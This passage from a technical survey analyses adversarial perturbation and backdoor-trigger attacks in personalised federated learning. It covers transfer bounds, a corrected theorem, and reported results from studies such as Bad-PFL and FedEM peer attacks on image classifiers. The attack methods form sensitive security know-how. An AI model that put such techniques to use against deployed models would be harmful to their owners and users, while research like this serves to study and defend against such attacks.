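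$$\nabla F_i(v_i) + \mu\,(v_i - w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_i - w = -\frac{1}{\mu}\nabla F_i(v_i)$$

If the gradient of the local loss is never longer than G, then v_i is at most G/μ away from w. Applying the same equation to another client j and subtracting gives

$$v_i - v_j = \frac{1}{\mu}\big(\nabla F_j(v_j) - \nabla F_i(v_i)\big), \qquad \lVert v_i - v_j\rVert \le \frac{2G}{\mu}$$

In the worst case, a peer's model is therefore twice as far from the victim's model as the global model w is. This happens only if the two clients' gradients have the maximum length G and point in opposite directions. If the clients have similar data and their gradients are nearly equal, their models almost coincide, even if both are far from w. Judged by the bound alone, the global model is a better source of perturbations than an unknown peer's model, but the model of a peer with data similar to the victim's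 can be better still.

Averaging strengthens the case for w under FedProx. Suppose K clients with equal amounts of data all take part in a round, and the server averages their local models to get the new global model w. The mean squared distance between two clients' models is 2K/(K − 1) times the mean squared distance from a client's model to w. With ten clients the ratio is about 2.2, so a typical peer is about one and a half times as far from the victim as w is.

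To get from distance to errors, assume that the loss on the perturbed image x′ changes by at most κ per unit of distance between two models' parameters. (Mathematicians call such a loss Lipschitz.) Then

$$L(v_i, x', y) \ge L(w, x', y) - \frac{\kappa G}{\mu}$$

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that classifies an image correctly gives that class the highest probability, which among C classes must be at least 1/C, so its loss is at most log C. The personalised model is therefore certain to make an error if

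$$L(w, x', y) > \log C + \frac{\kappa G}{\mu}$$

If the source is a peer's model, the last term doubles. With ten classes and κG/μ = 1, the loss on w would have to exceed 3.3, so w would have to give the correct class a probability below 3.7%. For a peer's model, that probability would have to be below 1.4%.

Many perturbations that do not reach the threshold will still fool v_i, because a model can make an error at a much lower loss. A more serious limitation is that κ and G are hard to determine for a deep network and may be so large that no perturbation within the budget reaches the threshold. The derivation also assumes that the client has trained to convergence. If training stops while the penalised objective still has a gradient of length r, the distance to w can be as large as (G + r)/μ. Plain fine-tuning has no penalty, but s steps of size η move the model at most ηsG, so this bound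 replaces G/μ.

### Differences in class distribution

The bound above ignores what the clients' data looks like. Xiong and colleagues try to include it in a theorem about FedProx. They measure the transferability of a perturbed image x′ by the difference between its losses on the attacker's and the victim's models,

$$\lvert L(v_j, x', y) - L(v_i, x', y)\rvert$$

and consider a smaller difference to mean better transfer. Both clients start a round from the same w and take m training steps. Their models move apart because different proportions of each class produce different gradients, and once the models differ, their gradients can differ further.

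The theorem as printed cannot be what Xiong and colleagues intend. If p_i(c) is the share of client i's examples that belong to class c, the bound contains the term

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_i(c) - p_j(c) \Big\rVert$$

Each client's shares add up to one, so this term is zero for any two clients, including two that have no classes in common. The proof uses one symbol for the gradients of all classes, which hides the problem. With a separate gradient g_c for each class, the difference between the clients' steps is the sum of (p_i(c) − p_j(c)) g_c, which does not generally cancel. The absolute values therefore belong inside the sum:

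$$D_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert p_i(c) - p_j(c)\rvert$$

D_ij is 0 if the clients have the same class proportions and 2 if they share no classes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, place the norm inside the sum in a similar, earlier bound, and Xiong and colleagues measure this same quantity in their experiments. The printed theorem also has a plus sign where the bound on the distance between the two models' parameters, from which it follows, has a multiplication. With both corrections, and with G_max for the longest class gradient, the theorem becomes

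$$\lvert L(v_j, x', y) - L(v_i, x', y)\rvert \le \kappa\,\eta\, D_{ij}\, G_{\max} \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$$

where η is the step size and γ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. If μ is larger than γ and the steps are small, the right-hand side stays below κD_ijG_max/(μ − γ) however long the clients train. This resembles the penalty bound, with the difference in class proportions in place of the factor 2.

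If μ is smaller than γ, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. With η = 0.01, γ − μ = 1 and 1,000 steps, it is about 21,000 κD_ijG_max. Adding up the lengths of the two clients' steps gives at most 20 κG_max, without any assumption about their class proportions. The theorem is therefore informative mainly when the penalty is strong, local training is short or the class proportions are almost identical.

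The same reasoning applies to server-initiated attacks if we replace the attacker's class proportions with those of the whole federation. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and ten clients, each with a different class. Any two clients are then 2 apart, and each is 1.8 from the overall mix. If two clients instead have the same two classes in equal shares, they are 0 apart and each is 1.6 from the overall mix. As with the penalty bound, w looks better than a random peer but worse than a well-matched one.

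Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for the first half of the argument, that differences in class proportions make parameters diverge. They compared the FedAvg model after one round with a centrally trained model, and the distance between the two grew as the clients' class proportions differed more from the overall mix. The effect was strongest in the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer. They did not test whether perturbations transferred.

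The theorem's proof assumes that every client's images of a given class come from the same distribution. Two hospitals that treat the same mix of cancers but use different scanners have D_ij = 0. The theorem therefore implies that their models are identical, but in practice they could differ considerably.

The theorem's upper bound limits the difference in loss between clients with similar class proportions, but it also allows clients with very different proportions to have similar losses. The bound alone therefore cannot confirm a link between similar data and successful attacks, although Xiong and colleagues say the theorem does. Their evidence for the link is a moderate correlation in their experiments.

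The difference in loss also does not determine whether an attack succeeds. If x′ has a loss of 0.1 on both models, the difference is zero, but both models classify the image correctly. If the loss is 3 on the attacker's model and 6 on the victim's, the transfer is poor under the definition, yet with ten classes both models must be wrong, because any loss above log 10 (about 2.3) guarantees an error. With C classes, the difference guarantees an error on the victim's model only if the loss on the attacker's model exceeds log C by more than the difference.

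## How well do attacks computed from the global model work?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*, computed perturbations on a global model and tested them on models that clients had fine-tuned from it. This is the simplest form of server-initiated attack, though the paper's main aim is to stop fine-tuned models from relying on misleading local cues. Qi and colleagues also provide direct evidence by comparing attacks computed from the global model with attacks computed from the victim's own model. Research on backdoors is less direct because the attacker also tampers with training, and research on public pre-trained models is less direct because the victims are outside any federation.

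### Transfer to fine-tuned models

A spurious feature is a cue that goes with the right answer in some settings but not in others. Photographs of climbers often show a rocky cliff, so a model may learn to recognise the cliff and then fail on someone climbing ice. Wang and colleagues created such a cue by colouring the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. Red might go with 0 in one environment and with 1 in the other. Each of 50 clients trained in one of the two environments, so the effects of colour largely cancelled out in the global model. Each client then fine-tuned that model on digits in its own colours. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with coloured objects (Coil20) and with two natural cues, which were hair colour in portraits that a model sorts by gender (CelebA) and the background in photographs of actions (BAR).

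To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues ran PGD on w and kept only the perturbed images that w misclassified. The transfer rate is the share of those images that v_i also misclassified. It was 56.1% on MNIST with a budget of 0.031, presumably for plain fine-tuning.

This is a different quantity from accuracy under attack, which counts every perturbed image. If q is the share of perturbed images that fool w, t is the transfer rate, and u is the share of the remaining images that v_i gets wrong, then

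$$1 - A_i(w) = q\,t + (1-q)\,u$$

Wang and colleagues chose budgets at which 30% to 50% of attacks succeeded. If that range refers to w, as seems likely, the first term is between 0.17 and 0.28, so v_i classified at most 83% of the perturbed images correctly. The true figure could be much lower, since u is unknown. Some of the errors may also be unrelated to the attack, because the global model classified only about 85% of unperturbed digits correctly and the definition of the transfer rate does not exclude images that model already misclassified.

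On MNIST, Coil20 and CelebA, attacks transferred less well during fine-tuning as the gap widened between a model's accuracy in its own environment and its accuracy in the other one. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the personalised model has come to rely on different features from w. PGD on w changes the features that w uses. Because w makes little use of colour, the attack mostly changes the digit's shape. It fails against a fine-tuned model that has learned its client's colours, because that model can still recognise the digit by colour.

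Transfer can fall for other reasons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A client may learn reliable local features, such as its user's handwriting. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* found that heterogeneous data and averaging reduce transfer between centrally trained and federated models, even before personalisation. A low transfer rate alone is therefore not enough to identify a spurious feature.

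### Should transfer be high or low?

Wang and colleagues want to keep transfer high because they use it as a gauge. A client has no data from other environments, so it can't measure how badly its model would do there, but it can compare its model with w on perturbed images. In their method, the client perturbs each of its training images once, using w, and adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss. The first penalises v_i for making different predictions from w on the perturbed images:

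$$R = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(w, x')\,\log p_c(v_i, x')$$

where p_c is the probability that a model gives to class c. The second is the distance between the parameters of v_i and w, much like Ditto's penalty.

A simpler method failed. Wang and colleagues first added the perturbed images to the client's training data with wrong labels, so that v_i would learn to make mistakes on them. Transfer rose, but so did the accuracy gap between environments, from 6 to 12 percentage points. Their explanation involves the length of the gradient. For a small perturbation, with g_v, g_w and θ as in the formula for gradient alignment, the rise in v_i's loss minus the rise in w's is about

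$$\epsilon\,\big(\lVert g_v\rVert \cos\theta - \lVert g_w\rVert\big)$$

Fine-tuning can increase this quantity by making g_v longer, without bringing the models' features closer together. For example, if cos θ is 0.5, making g_v 60% longer increases the victim's loss as much as raising cos θ to 0.8 would. The distance term in the final method discourages this shortcut.

The table gives the results on MNIST. The accuracies on a client's own colours are calculated from the worst-case accuracy and the gap that Wang and colleagues report.

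| Model | Accuracy on the client's own colours | Accuracy on the other colours | Transfer rate from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | about 85% | about 85% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 98.9% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 87.0% | 68.2% |

A defender against server-initiated attacks wants transfer to be low, and with an ordinary global model the two aims do conflict. The first term in the loss teaches v_i to repeat w's mistakes on perturbed images, and the transfer rate rose by 12 points. Attacks computed directly on v_i became only slightly more successful, rising from 47.8% to 50.1%, so most of the added risk comes from attackers who have w. (The direct rates are not comparable with the transfer rates, which leave out every image that failed to fool w.)

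Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on the client. A client that sees only its own colours is better off with plain fine-tuning, because it otherwise loses about four points of accuracy and becomes easier to fool with attacks computed from w. A client that also sees the other colours gains about 17 points of accuracy on them. For that client, the lower transfer rate under plain fine-tuning is poor protection, because the fine-tuned model gets many ordinary inputs wrong without any attack.

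The conflict would largely disappear if the global model w resisted perturbations. If 40% of perturbed images fool w and 68.2% of those transfer, then 27% of all perturbed images fool both models. If adversarial training reduced the 40% to 10%, only 7% would fool both at the same transfer rate, and the client would be copying mostly correct predictions. Wang and colleagues trained w on ordinary images, so their experiments do not test this.

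Keeping the personalised model v_i close to the global model w also passes on w's faults. When the global model's own accuracy gap was 2.1 points instead of 0.5, the gap after the method was applied was 12.4 points instead of 8.1. That was still far smaller than the 28.5 points after plain fine-tuning.

### Triggers optimised on the global model

Like a server-initiated perturbation, a backdoor trigger must still work after the global model w is personalised into v_i. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of trigger against six personalisation methods on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten characters. One malicious client could change only its own training data. For three of the attacks, it added a pattern, such as a small grid in the corner, to half of its images and relabelled them as the target class.

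Methods that share the whole model, including Ditto, FedEM and fine-tuning, gave little protection. With FedRep, the most successful trigger worked less than 20% of the time and the others less than 10%. FedBN gave the second-best protection on CIFAR-10, but when all clients had similar data it gave none on the larger of two networks, because the clients' normalisation layers were then much alike. The backdoor in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* worked far more often under FedRep than those triggers did, but that study had only four clients, which gave the attacker much more influence on the shared layers.

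Qin and colleagues found that FedRep's private heads made it resistant. The shared layers had learned the trigger, and images containing it formed a separate cluster among the features. But the honest clients had trained their heads only on images without the trigger, so the heads had not learned to connect that cluster with the target class.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Qin and colleagues took models trained with FedAvg, reset the final layer to random values and retrained only that layer on each client's clean data. The success rate of the grid trigger fell from 89.2% to 39.3% on the larger network and from 76.5% to 6.4% on the smaller one. Retraining the same layer without resetting it left the rates at 90.1% and 71.0%. Even fine-tuning the whole smaller network for 50 epochs did not change the success rate of another trigger, possibly because each client had too few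 clean images to overwrite it.

Private layers may not block perturbations computed on the shared layers, even though these results might suggest that they would. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bad-PFL* that older triggers fail because they resemble nothing in the honest clients' data. Their trigger is a faint pattern, different for each image, that they optimise on the global model. One part imitates features of the target class, and the other hides features of the true class. Honest clients' heads already associate the imitated features with the target class, because they use those features to classify the clients' own images.

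In the main experiments, 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and each part of the trigger could change a pixel value by at most 4/255. The table compares the trigger with the most successful of six older attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Method of personalisation | Best older attack: success on personalised models | Bad-PFL: success on personalised models |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 88.9% | 99.7% |
| Ditto | 79.2% | 94.1% |
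| FedBN | 59.5% | 82.2% |
| FedRep | 28.4% | 98.0% |

FedRep goes from the most resistant of these methods to one of the least resistant. Fan and colleagues suggest that its clients are easy to attack because they all use the same feature extractor, while FedBN's private normalisation layers make each client's features somewhat different. Further fine-tuning barely affected the trigger. After 45 steps on clean data, it still worked 97% of the time under FedRep and 80% under FedBN, whereas the success rate of one older attack on FedBN fell from 59% to 18%.

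The success of the older triggers also depended heavily on how closely the personalised models were tied to the global model. Under Ditto, one of these triggers succeeded 95% of the time on the global model and 69% on the personalised models. When Fan and colleagues removed the penalty that pulls the personalised models towards the global one, success on the personalised models fell to 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

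### What Bad-PFL implies for attacks without poisoning

Fan and colleagues show that a small pattern optimised on w can control personalised models whose private layers the attacker has never seen. If their explanation is right, some of this effect should remain without any poisoning, because the models learn the features that the trigger imitates from honest training alone. Their attack still reached a 94% success rate when only one of 100 clients was malicious.

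Another experiment suggests that the pattern contains real features of the target class. Fan and colleagues trained a new network from scratch, with noise added to the target class's training images to hide its features. It recognised only 6.7% of that class's clean test images, compared with 80.3% after ordinary training. When they also added the trigger's imitation of the class to the noisy images, the figure rose to 39.1%, so the new network learned something about the real class from a pattern made for a different model.

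The success rates in the table still don't measure how well a server-initiated attack would work, because the malicious clients train w to respond to the trigger, and the trigger and the model adapt to each other over many rounds. Fan and colleagues don't report testing the trigger on models from a federation without malicious clients, so their results can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoning.

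One of their tests comes close to an ordinary server-initiated attack. It used only the part of the trigger that hides the true class, which is a single gradient step on w's loss. The success rate fell to 13.7% under FedBN and 12.8% under FedRep. But these rates count only images the victim assigned to the target class. The noise could have caused many other errors, which an untargeted attacker would count as successes. Accuracy under attack on the same images would have been more informative.

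### Perturbations computed on public encoders

Outside federated learning, many developers download a public encoder, a pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of features, and train their own classifier on top. An attacker can download the same encoder and is then in much the same position as a server under FedRep, with the encoder in place of the shared layers φ.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, show how to choose the victim's wrong answer without knowing its classifier. The attacker picks an image x_t from the class it wants the victim to predict and looks for a small perturbation that brings the encoder's features for x close to those for x_t:

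$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

If the two lists of features are nearly the same, almost any classifier on top of φ will give both images the same label.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10 but with different methods. They trained a network to produce the perturbations instead of running a separate search for each image. When the attacker trained this network on CIFAR-10 images, the victim predicted the chosen class for essentially all perturbed images if its own task was CIFAR-10. The rate was 93% if the task was STL10, another set of everyday objects, and 61% if it was ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. An attacker that trained the network on animal photographs reached 98% on ANIMALS10. A federated server that has only public images may similarly be less successful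 against clients whose images are different.

Other recent attacks are meant to disrupt the features in general, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, change an image to distort its features as much as possible, then measure the damage on several downstream tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) also targets the encoder's attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of an image against each other. Neither attack uses knowledge of the victim's task.

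The comparison with FedRep is close because Lei and colleagues assume that the victim uses the encoder unchanged. They list persistence after fine-tuning as a property of the attack, but a new classifier on a fixed encoder is an easier target than a model whose encoder has also changed. Fine-tuning the whole network changes the features that the attacker has matched. For clients that do this, the fall in transfer that Wang and colleagues observed during fine-tuning is more relevant than the near-perfect success rates on fixed encoders.

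## How well do attacks computed from a personalised model work?

Fine-tuning weakens an attack computed from w because it moves the victim's model away from w. An intruder who copies v_i from the victim's device avoids this problem because the copy includes the changes from fine-tuning. An attack that a peer computes from its own model v_j is often weaker still, because v_j has also moved away from w, perhaps in a different direction.

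### The victim's own model

Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to PGD computed from their own gradients, and federated training does little to change that. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* tested this attack on shared federated models, using ten steps and changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, from 92.3% to 0.02%, and that of a small convolutional network from 76.8% to 4.0%. On ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic set of photographs, it reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 60.6% to 15.7% with a limit of only 2/255.

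The paper also concludes that federated models resist such attacks better than centrally trained ones with the same clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, where both models have about 90% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack is 0.05% for the federated model and 0.01% for the central one, or five images against one. The difference is larger for the small network (3.7% against 1.2%) and on ImageNet200 (13.4% against 3.7%), but an intruder would still succeed most of the time.

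The models above were shared. Under plain FedAvg every client runs w, so the server-initiated, client-initiated and peer attacks are identical. Once clients personalise, only the client-initiated attack still uses the victim's exact gradients. Neither fine-tuning nor mixing trains a network to resist perturbations, so an undefended v_i should be about as vulnerable as a shared model at these budgets. Direct attacks on Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned digit models succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers had deliberately chosen budgets at which many attacks would fail.

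### Peer attacks under FedEM

Kim and colleagues ran what they believe is the first study of attacks between clients in a federation. They trained 40 clients in three ways: with FedAvg, with FedEM using three components, and separately with no sharing. They used CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News, a set of news articles that the model classifies as real or fake. For CelebA, they combined four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing a hat, into one task with 16 classes. A supplement adds CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 50 clients.

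Every client attacked every other client using ten steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Kim and colleagues also computed attacks from an outsider's model, which they trained separately with FedAvg from a different random seed. The table gives average accuracies across clients.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under peer attack | Accuracy under outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
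| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| | Separate | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| | Separate | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| | Separate | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | FedEM | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
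| | Separate | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

FedAvg's accuracies of zero are white-box results, so they show how badly an undefended model does when the attack loses nothing in transfer. On CIFAR-10, FedEM raises accuracy under peer attack to 0.13 and separate training raises it to 0.33, but clean accuracy is lower with FedEM than with FedAvg and lowest with separate training. Kim and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and argue that personalisation can get around it by giving clients much of the benefit of both.

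The benefit to robustness is small in absolute terms. At an accuracy of 0.13, the victim still misclassifies 87% of the images a peer sends it. On CIFAR-100 the benefit almost disappears, with an accuracy of 0.03 for FedEM and 0.01 for FedAvg. The CIFAR-100 models classify only about a third of clean images correctly, so many images may be so close to a decision boundary that even a poorly aimed perturbation is enough to cause an error.

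Under FedEM, a peer did more damage than the outsider on every data set except CIFAR-100. With separate training, the outsider did slightly more damage than a peer on both CelebA and CIFAR-100. A peer that trains alone learns from only a small part of the data, so its model may classify too poorly to provide useful gradients. The outsider in this experiment had a model trained with FedAvg, which a real outsider could not easily produce without access to similar data.

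The Fake News results are weaker evidence about real attacks than the image results. The classifier's input is a list of numbers that BERT, a language model, computes from the article. Kim and colleagues perturbed those numbers directly, and there may be no article from which BERT would compute the perturbed ones.

### How different the clients' models were

Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of clients' models on CIFAR-10, and how closely the models' gradients aligned. On their gradient scale, 0 means that the gradients point in the same direction.

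| Training | Boundary distance, legitimate direction | Boundary distance, adversarial direction | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| Separate | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |

All three measures rank the training methods in the same order as accuracy under peer attack. The theory of transfer predicts this, but the result only weakly confirms it. There are only three methods, one of which has identical models by construction, and the other two differ greatly in clean accuracy as well as in how similar their clients' models are.

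Most attacks succeeded under FedEM, even though the average distance between the attacker's and victim's boundaries in the adversarial direction was about as large as the perturbation budget of 4.5. If the victim's boundary were always that much further away than the attacker's, hardly any perturbation within the budget could reach it. However, the standard deviation across clients was 4.81, larger than the average, so a few pairs of very different models probably account for much of the distance. The victim's boundary may also have been closer than the attacker's in many successful attacks.

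The alignment scores are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues don't give a formula. If the scores are angles in radians, 0.78 is about 45 degrees and 1.31 is about 75 degrees, so a small perturbation made on a FedEM peer would have roughly 71% of its full effect on the victim, and one made on a separately trained peer would have roughly 26%. If the scores are instead one minus the cosine, the figures would be 22% and −31%. The negative figure would mean that a typical perturbation from a separately trained peer makes the victim more confident in the right answer.

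### More steps, further tuning and colluding peers

Ten steps of PGD do not give the strongest attack that a peer can make. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of steps, accuracy fell further under FedEM. Ten steps are barely enough to use up the perturbation budget, so they leave almost no time to improve the perturbation within it. More steps made little difference to clients that had trained separately, because extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model, which helps little when the target model is very different.

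Further training on each client's own data had the opposite effect. When clients started from the FedAvg model, their accuracy under peer attack rose steadily as their models moved apart, but their clean accuracy eventually fell because the models overfitted. FedEM clients, whose models were already personalised, gained some robustness, and their clean accuracy changed less. This extra training should not help against an intruder, who can wait until it finishes and then copy the resulting model.

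The similarity of the clients' data also affects how well these attacks work. Kim and colleagues sorted the classes into three groups and gave each client its own mixture of the groups. When they made these mixtures more alike, FedEM's clean accuracy and its robustness to attacks from other clients both fell, presumably because the clients' mixing weights became more alike.

Kim and colleagues then let up to three clients collude, each with data from a different group. Each colluder computed a perturbation for the same image, and the attack used the average:

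$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{3}\,(\delta_{v_1} + \delta_{v_2} + \delta_{v_3})$$

The success rate against FedEM rose with the number of colluders. The average of the colluders' perturbations is always within the budget, but it can be much shorter than the budget allows. For example, three perpendicular perturbations of length 4.5 have an average of length 4.5/√3, or about 2.6. The colluders could scale the average up to 4.5, or run PGD on the average of their models' losses, so they could probably do better than they did in the experiment.

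Under FedEM, a single peer may not need colluders, since it has all three components and could search for a perturbation that works against many possible mixtures. In the main experiment, each attacker used only its own mixture. The accuracy of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the accuracy of an undefended FedEM client against a capable peer.

### Problems with the measure

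The clean accuracies in Kim and colleagues' table come from the victim's data, and the accuracies under peer attack from the attacker's. If D_i is the victim's test data and D_j the attacker's, the two quantities are

$$\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\mathbf{1}[v_i(x)=y] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_j}\mathbf{1}[v_i(x+\delta_{v_j})=y]$$

The difference between them therefore includes two effects, the perturbation and the change of data. Suppose a FedEM client classifies 76% of its own images correctly but only 40% of the attacker's unaltered images, because the attacker has mostly lorries and ships and the victim mostly cats and dogs. If accuracy fell to 13% under attack, the perturbation would account for 27 percentage points of the drop, not 63. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy on the attacker's unaltered images, so readers can't separate the two effects.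 The problem is smaller for FedAvg, because its clients all use a model trained on everyone's data.

Using the attacker's own inputs is realistic for a spammer, but less so for someone who alters a hospital's scans, because those scans come from the victim's patients.

A second problem is that a poor classifier can look robust. A model that labels every image "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, and no perturbation can reduce it. That is close to FedEM's 0.13 under attack, although the model is useless. The separately trained clients on CIFAR-10 are a milder case. They kept an accuracy of 0.33 under attack, down from 0.38, and lost none to the outsider's attack, but they misclassified 62% of clean images, which is more than most people would accept. On Fake News, separately trained models had good clean accuracy but were no more robust to peers than FedEM.

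Accuracy under attack also varies widely between clients. For FedEM on CelebA, accuracy under peer attack had a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Some clients must have been much safer than average, and others may have had almost no protection. An attacker that can choose its victims will do better than average.

### Peer attacks under FedProx

Peers did even more damage in the newer experiments by Xiong and colleagues. The clients trained with FedProx and attacked each other with perturbations computed on their own local models. The federations had 10 or 100 clients and trained for 400 rounds on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used either VGG11 or a larger WideResNet, and the data was split either evenly or with different proportions of each class.

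The four attacks each ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same as PGD. The other three modify the gradients to make the perturbation depend less on the source model. DIFGSM, for instance, computes the gradients on randomly resized copies of the image. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 75.6% to 97.8%. Under attack, it was below 1% in all 32 combinations of data set, split, network and attack.

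The larger number of steps probably helps explain why these results are so much worse than FedEM's 13%, and so, most likely, does FedProx itself. FedProx clients return to the same w at the start of every round and then train for only one to three passes over their data, so their models have little time to move apart. Two FedEM clients, by contrast, can give most of their weight to different components, which are separate networks. A larger budget is unlikely to explain the gap. If both papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of only 1.74, well below the 4.5 that Kim and colleagues allowed. The special attacks do not explain the gap either, since BIM was as successful as the others.

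Xiong and colleagues also plotted attack success against the distance between the two clients' parameters, and found that success fell sharply as the distance grew. This agrees with the effect of further tuning in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But this result is hard to reconcile with accuracies below 1% even for clients with different class proportions, unless those clients' models were still close together. Xiong and colleagues do not report the strength of the FedProx penalty or how much the clients differed when these accuracies were measured. They write that attacks on undefended models were slightly less effective when the data differed, but their tables show only "below 1" in both cases.

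In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues compared differences in class proportions with the loss difference, their measure of transfer. The rank correlations were just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two data sets, so the ranking by class proportions accounts for roughly 16% and 25% of the variation in the ranking by loss difference. They call the relationship statistically significant, with a p-value near zero. The p-value is probably too low if they treated every pair of clients as a separate observation, because ten clients make 90 pairs of attacker and victim, and one unusual client appears in 18 of them. Similar data seems to help an attacker, as the corrected version of their theorem suggests, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between pairs.

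### Peers that have only their data

Some applications try to hide the model's parameters even from the devices that train it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* gives the example of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, where a client would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages to get the model. The paper's attackers therefore use only a substitute model, trained on their pooled data, to attack the shared federated model, which is not personalised.

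The paper's measure avoids some of the problems described above. Write s for the substitute, f for the target and x′ for the perturbed version of x. The transfer rate is

$$\frac{\big|\{x : s(x)=y,\; s(x')\neq y,\; f(x)=y,\; f(x')\neq y\}\big|}{\big|\{x : s(x)=y,\; s(x')\neq y,\; f(x)=y\}\big|}$$

This measure counts only images that the substitute and the target both classified correctly before the attack, and that fooled the substitute afterwards. Poor accuracy therefore doesn't make a target look more robust and, unlike in Wang and colleagues' transfer rate, mistakes that the target would have made anyway don't count as successful attacks.

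In the main experiment, 100 clients held equal, random shares of CIFAR-10, or 500 training images each. A plainly trained ResNet50 substitute had a transfer rate of only about 3% with the data of one or two clients. The rates rose to 36% with one client's data and 48% with two when the attackers made two ordinary improvements, altering their training images at random for more variety and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, had a transfer rate above 80% with the data of three clients.

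More data did not always help. The plain substitute's transfer rate reached about 90% with data from 20 clients, but was only 71.9% with all the training data. The paper suggests that a substitute trained on little data is inaccurate, and that once it is accurate enough, the difference between its central training and the target's federated training matters more. To test this, the attackers kept their clients' data separate and trained the substitute by federated learning. The transfer rate then kept rising with the number of clients, up to 99%. This suggests that an attacker does better by matching the target's training method as well as its data.

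Substitutes trained on the actual training data also did better than those trained on different images from the same distribution, and substitutes trained on CIFAR-100 were ineffective against a CIFAR-10 model. In smaller federations, each client has a larger share of the data and is more dangerous. One malicious client out of 10 achieved a transfer rate above 60%, and three out of 30 achieved more than 70%.

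The paper compares the attack from pooled data with one in which the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers to queries. The query-based attack did slightly better than the default version of the pooled-data attack, but worse than the version with a federated substitute. Matching the data of one client took 500 queries, which a provider might charge for or notice.

A victim that fine-tunes the shared model would probably be harder to fool than these rates suggest, because the attackers don't know how it changed the model. But most peers in a personalised federation are better equipped than these attackers. Under FedEM or Ditto, they receive complete shared models, so they don't need to build a substitute from 500 images.

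### Are personalised models more exposed than centralised ones?

Fan and Chen report in their abstract that the most common personalised federated learning methods are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than centralised training. They base this on a theoretical analysis and on experiments with several data sets, in which peer attacks significantly reduced accuracy. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that personalisation made clients safer.

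The two papers use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare FedEM with FedAvg, where every peer has the victim's exact model, so any difference between clients' models can only help the victim. Centralised training does not require peers, and a company can keep the model on its own computers, so an attacker has to build a substitute. A personalised federation, by contrast, gives attackers shared parameters, a common training history and often a model very like the victim's. A personalised model can therefore be safer than one trained with FedAvg but more exposed than a centralised one.

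*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* provides some support for this explanation, though its federated models are shared rather than personalised. It measured transfer rates between models trained in the two ways, after stopping training for both at similar clean accuracy.

| Source model | Target model | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Small network on CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 on ImageNet200 |
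|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Centralised | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Centralised | Federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Federated | Centralised | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Federated | Federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |

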